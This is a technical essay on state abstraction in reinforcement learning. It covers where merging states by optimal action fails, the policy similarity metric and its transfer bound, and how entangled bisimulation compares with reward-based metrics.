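*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five rules for merging the states of an MDP. The loosest rule merges states that have the same optimal action, so a policy that picks one action per group can still be optimal. But an agent that learns action values for the merged states may never find that policy.

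Suppose an episode lasts one step. In state 1, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. In state 2, a earns 11 and b earns 10. Action a is better by 1 in both states, so the rule merges them. Suppose also that the two states are equally common in the agent's data, and that whoever collected the data chose a 90 per cent of the time in state 1 but only 10 per cent of the time in state 2. Most examples of a then come from the state with low rewards, and most examples of b from the state with high rewards:

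average for a = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

average for b = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The agent picks b and loses 1 in either state. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A much smaller imbalance would also cause it here. At 55 and 45 per cent both averages are 5.5, and any split more uneven than that favours b.

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives the general form of this calculation. The merged model is a weighted average over the original states, and the weights can differ between actions. If the agent collects its own data and can't tell the two states apart, it chooses action *a* equally often in both. The weights are then equal, and the averages of 6 and 5 favour the right action. In a one-step task, the danger therefore comes from data collected by someone who could tell the states apart.

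In longer tasks, better data may not help. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives an example with two moves and no discounting. In the table, "Rich" and "Poor" are the two states the agent can reach with its first move.

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | earns 0, leads to Rich | earns 1, leads to Poor |
| Rich | earns 3 | earns 3 |
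| Poor | earns 0 | earns 1 |

The best plan is to start with a, which earns a total reward of 3. Action b is optimal in both Rich and Poor, so the rule can merge them. The merged state has only one value, v, so from Start, a appears to be worth 0 + v and b 1 + v. The agent therefore chooses b whatever v is, and earns a total of 2.

The PSM is stricter than this rule because it also compares later actions, but in these two examples the episode ends right after the merged states. The PSM distance is therefore still 0 between states 1 and 2, and also between Rich and Poor if the policy takes b in both.

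### What a learner needs to keep

Walsh and colleagues summarise what Li, Walsh and Littman proved about the five rules. Planning here means computing the best policy of the merged task from its rewards and transitions. The Q-learning algorithm estimates the optimal value of each action from experience.

| States merge if they share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions between groups (bisimulation) | optimal | optimal |
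| the value of every action under every policy | optimal | optimal |
| the optimal value of every action | optimal | optimal |
| the best action and its value | optimal | optimal, though the estimates may never settle |
| only the best action | can fail | can fail |

Adding the value of the best action repairs the loosest rule. It separates state 1 from state 2 (values 1 and 11) and Rich from Poor (3 and 1). Walsh and colleagues illustrate the difference with grid worlds in which each state has a colour, a counter and two coordinates. An algorithm learns from solved tasks which of these features matter and ignores the others in new tasks. If it compares states by the best action and its value, it keeps both coordinates, which is enough to plan optimally. If it compares them by the best action alone, it keeps only one coordinate and the resulting policy is suboptimal.

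However, this repair makes the rule too restrictive again. The first states of the two short chains, x0 and y0, have the same best actions but values of 1.9 and 5.7, so an agent using the repaired rule would have to learn them separately.

Allowing small differences in value helps only a little. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers merging states whose optimal values differ by at most ε for every action. This reduces the return by at most 2ε · R_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε. No return can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05. Hutter's main result also covers merged processes that aren't MDPs, but it still requires the optimal values to be nearly equal within each group.

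Another solution is to avoid learning values in the merged task. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, may still work with the loosest rule. Imitation also works, because a learner that copies actions never averages their rewards. The agents trained with PSEs in the jumping task learned by imitation. In the tests with video backgrounds, the agents learned values, but matching observations there earn the same rewards, so merging them doesn't distort the averages.

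Jong and Stone limit the merging to options, which are sub-policies that an agent can follow for several steps. Inside an option, the agent ignores features that seem irrelevant to the best action. A higher-level learner still uses the full state and compares the option with ordinary actions, so it can stop using an option where ignoring those features does harm. They test this on a simulated taxi, where the passenger's destination doesn't matter until the passenger is on board.

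### How far the transfer bound reaches

Copying actions also avoids the averaging problem, and the transfer bound that Agarwal and colleagues proved limits how often the copied actions are wrong. Write D(y) for the discounted sum of disagreements that it limits, starting from a new state y whose nearest old state is x. The bound is then

D(y) ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · PSM(x, y).

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. D(y) equals the disagreement in y, denoted TV, plus γ times the average of D over the next states. The difficulty is that the copied policy determines these next states, while the PSM compares next states under the optimal policies.

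Suppose first that the agent took the optimal action in y. The Wasserstein distance W in the PSM comes from a shipping plan that pairs next states of y with next states of x. Each next state's nearest match is at least as close as the state the plan pairs it with, so the induction assumption implies that the average of D is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times W.

Agarwal and colleagues then correct for the chance that the copied action was wrong. D can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), and they allow a correction of 2 · TV/(1 − γ). Discounting this by γ and adding the current step's TV gives TV · (1 + 2γ/(1 − γ)), which equals TV · (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). Adding the part for the next states gives (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · (TV + γW), where TV + γW is the PSM distance.

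This bound is of little use when γ is close to 1. Since D is at most 1/(1 − γ), the bound is informative only for PSM distances below 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.503 at γ = 0.99. A single certain disagreement k steps ahead adds 0.99ᵏ to the distance, so it must be at least 69 steps away for the bound to be informative. A successful run in the jumping task takes only 57 steps, so in that task the bound is informative only when the distance is 0.

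The factor of 2 in the correction is unnecessary. D always lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so changing the action with probability TV can change its average by at most TV/(1 − γ). With this smaller correction, the same proof gives

D(y) ≤ PSM(x, y)/(1 − γ),

which is informative for any distance below 1. A single disagreement then only has to be one step ahead.

The factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the improved bound cannot be reduced in general. Suppose action a is always optimal in the old task. In the new task, a is also optimal at every step except step k, where the agent must take b. If it takes a at step k, it enters a trap where b is optimal at every later step. Because b is never optimal in the old task, the agent keeps taking a. The PSM distance at the start is γᵏ, and the discounted disagreements from step k onwards add up to γᵏ/(1 − γ), which equals the improved bound.

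### What a disagreement costs

The bound counts wrong actions, not lost return. In the jumping task, one wrong action can reduce the return by about 88. Elsewhere a wrong action may barely reduce it, but the PSM counts both the same way.

To turn the count into a bound on the lost return, let G be the largest amount by which any action's value falls short of the best action's value in the same state. Copying loses the discounted sum of these shortfalls along the agent's path, which is at most G · D(y). Calculating G requires action values, and hence the rewards that the PSM leaves out.

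Two tasks with one state each show how misleading the count can be. In the first, action a earns 1.01 per step and action b earns 1. In the second, the rewards are swapped. With γ = 0.9, the PSM distance is 10, the largest possible, because the best actions differ at every step. But an agent that copies the best action from one task to the other loses only 0.01 per step, or 0.1 out of a return of 10.1. The all-action bisimulation distance is also 0.1. The earlier example was the reverse, since its two tasks had the same best action but almost the largest possible reward-based distance.

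The PSM also changes abruptly between neighbouring states. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if a policy picks one action in each state from a finite set and varies continuously over a connected set of states, it must pick the same action everywhere. Any policy that uses more than one action therefore has boundaries where the action switches, and the PSM puts the states on either side of a boundary at least 1 apart.

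In the jumping task, the image in which the agent must jump differs from the previous image by only one pixel of movement, but the PSM distance between them is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, the largest in the task. Distances between states further from the jump are also poorly ordered. A state 10 steps before the jump is 1.80 from a state 11 steps before it, but only 1.68 from a state 25 steps before it. The metric identifies exact counterparts correctly but ranks states that almost match badly. This may be one reason why training a network to match PSM distances directly worked so poorly in this task, while the contrastive loss, which relies mainly on the closest match, did well.

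### Which optimal actions to compare

The PSM needs optimal policies for the training environments. To test how much this matters, Agarwal and colleagues computed the PSM in the jumping task from policies that took the wrong action with probability ε. With optimal policies and RandConv's altered images, PSEs had solved 87 per cent of the test tasks on the wide split. Results on that split stayed close to those with optimal policies up to ε = 0.4 and worsened only at ε = 0.5, where the policy is completely random.

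This isn't surprising if the program still compares states along the optimal runs. The total variation distance between two such policies is 1 − 2ε when the best actions differ and 0 when they agree. At ε = 0.4, every distance shrinks to a fifth of its size, but the order stays the same. At ε = 0.5, all distances are 0. The network also continued to imitate the correct actions, so the errors affected only the metric.

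Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the error in a PSM distance is at most the sum of two terms, one for each state, which measure how far the imperfect policy departs from the optimal one over time. At ε = 0.4, the first step alone contributes 0.4 to each term, while no exact distance in the jumping task exceeds 2. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than the experimental result. However, the experiment covers only random errors that are equally likely everywhere. A trained policy can consistently make a mistake in one environment but not in another, which would change the order of distances. The method for learning skills in mazes avoids part of this problem by comparing recorded actions over very short distances.

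The PSM can give the wrong distance even for optimal policies if a task has more than one. Suppose a goal is two steps north and two steps east. An agent can go north twice and then east twice, or east twice and then north twice. If the policies in two identical environments take different routes, their actions differ at all four steps. With γ = 0.9, the PSM distance is 3.44, while both reward-based metrics correctly give 0. Agarwal and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each environment has a unique optimal policy.

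Ties between actions are common in practice, but learned value estimates can make tied actions look unequal. In one training run on Jong and Stone's example, Q-learning estimated the values of the two equally good actions in Rich as 3.00 and 2.60. Anyone who looked only at the higher estimate would think that Rich and Poor needed different actions. Jong and Stone therefore repeat the training 25 times and test statistically whether some action is optimal in all the states they want to merge.

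A distance can't treat two states as identical whenever they share an optimal action. Suppose only a is optimal in the first state, both a and b are optimal in the second, and only b is optimal in the third. The second state would be at distance 0 from both of the others. By the triangle inequality, the first and third would also be at distance 0 from each other, although they share no optimal action.

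The PSM also depends on the names of actions. Agarwal and colleagues mention a task in which an agent moves left or right to reach a goal. Mirroring the image swaps the best actions, so the PSM puts an image and its mirror image far apart. This is correct for a network that gives similar representations the same action, but it prevents the agent from using what the two situations share. If two environments have different sets of actions, total variation distance isn't defined between their policies. Tao and colleagues' metric can still compare such environments because it pairs each action with its closest counterpart.

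Pairing actions also has a drawback. Le Lan and colleagues tested lax bisimulation, a metric that pairs actions, on 100 randomly generated MDPs with 200 states and 5 actions each. When they estimated the value of an unknown state from its nearest known neighbour, lax bisimulation did much better than the ordinary bisimulation metric. But it failed to generalise when they copied the values of individual actions, because the best action in one state may have a different name in the other.

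Finally, a change of goal can make old similarities useless. Suppose a corridor has a goal at its right-hand end, so the best action is always to go right. If the policy continues to go right after reaching the goal, every PSM distance is 0, and a network that reproduces the metric keeps no information about the agent's position. If the designer then moves the goal to the middle, the agent needs to know which side of the goal it is on. The on-policy bisimulation metric would have preserved this information, because the number of steps to the reward differs between states. Reward-based similarity can also lose information that a new goal requires, as in the example of the robot with two bins, but in the corridor it transfers better than the PSM.

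### Comparing both kinds of metric fairly

*Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (Bertran, Talbott et al., 2022) puts the two families into one framework, which starts from any distance G between two state-action pairs. Using the difference in rewards as G gives a reward-based metric, while using the difference between the policy's average actions gives a metric like the PSM.

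They also correct an error in how both families estimate distances. DBC draws the actions of the two states independently. For continuous actions, the PSM replaces the Wasserstein distance with an average over independently drawn next states. As a result, a state can be at a positive distance from itself, as s1 was under the revised metric in the earlier coin-toss example.

Entangled bisimulation uses the same random numbers for both states. When a state is compared with itself, both copies then take the same action and move to the same next state, so every sampled distance is 0. For two different states, the method averages

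G + c · d(next state, next state),

where c is a discount factor and the two next states also come from shared random numbers. Bertran and colleagues show that this average equals the version with the Wasserstein distance if the components of the next state are independent and the distance has a suitable form. Otherwise it is an upper bound. The action-based version compares the actions of the agent's current policy, so it doesn't need an optimal policy in advance.

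The experiments used six simulated-robot tasks with a moving camera, with two background videos in training and 30 unseen ones in testing. Every method with a metric was built on DrQ. The table gives average scores over the six tasks, with five runs per task. The smaller network had 200 units in each hidden layer instead of 1,000.

| Method | What it compares | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
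| SAC | nothing | 109 | 75 |
| DrQ | nothing | 289 | 279 |
| DrQ with DBC | rewards | 196 | 239 |
| DrQ with entangled bisimulation | rewards | 447 | 390 |
| DrQ with PSM | actions | 397 | 390 |
| DrQ with entangled bisimulation | actions | 420 | 403 |

On the large network, the action-based method scored twice as high as the reward-based one without the correction. The reward-based method was slightly ahead with the correction, and the two were almost equal on the small network. The correction more than doubled the reward-based score but raised the action-based one by only 6 per cent. Bertran and colleagues tuned the weight of each metric and reported only the best setting, which may favour the metrics over plain DrQ but shouldn't favour either type of metric over the other.

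Much of the apparent advantage of comparing actions in tests like this one may therefore come from poor estimates of reward-based distances. The result doesn't carry over to the jumping task, where nothing is random and even the exact reward-based metric gives the wrong matches. New backgrounds and camera angles are also the most favourable case for reward-based similarity.

Shared random numbers don't correct the "too permissive" error either. In the coin-toss example, the agent chooses between a0 and a1 in s1 and between a0 and a2 in s2. If the same toss decides both choices, the agent either takes a0 in both states or takes a1 in s1 and a2 in s2. The rewards match on every toss, and the reward-based distance between s1 and s2 is 0. If G is instead 1 for different actions and 0 for identical ones, the distance is d = ½ + (γ/2) · d, so d ≈ 0.91 at γ = 0.9.

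*Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also builds on sequences of actions. It describes its training as closely related to the PSM's, but contrasts its approach with matching distances one step at a time.

A weighted sum of two valid choices of G is also valid, so the framework allows a hybrid. Suppose G weights the difference in rewards by w and the difference in actions by 1 − w. In the two chains with rewards of 1 and 3, the true counterparts x0 and y0 are then 3.8w apart, and the mismatched states x0 and y1 are at least 2.9w + (1 − w) apart. The true counterpart is certain to be closer if w is below 0.53. But x0 and y0 are still some distance apart for any w above 0, so some of the "too restrictive" error remains. The limit on w also depends on the scale of the rewards, and would fall to 0.27 if the rewards in both chains were three times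 as large.
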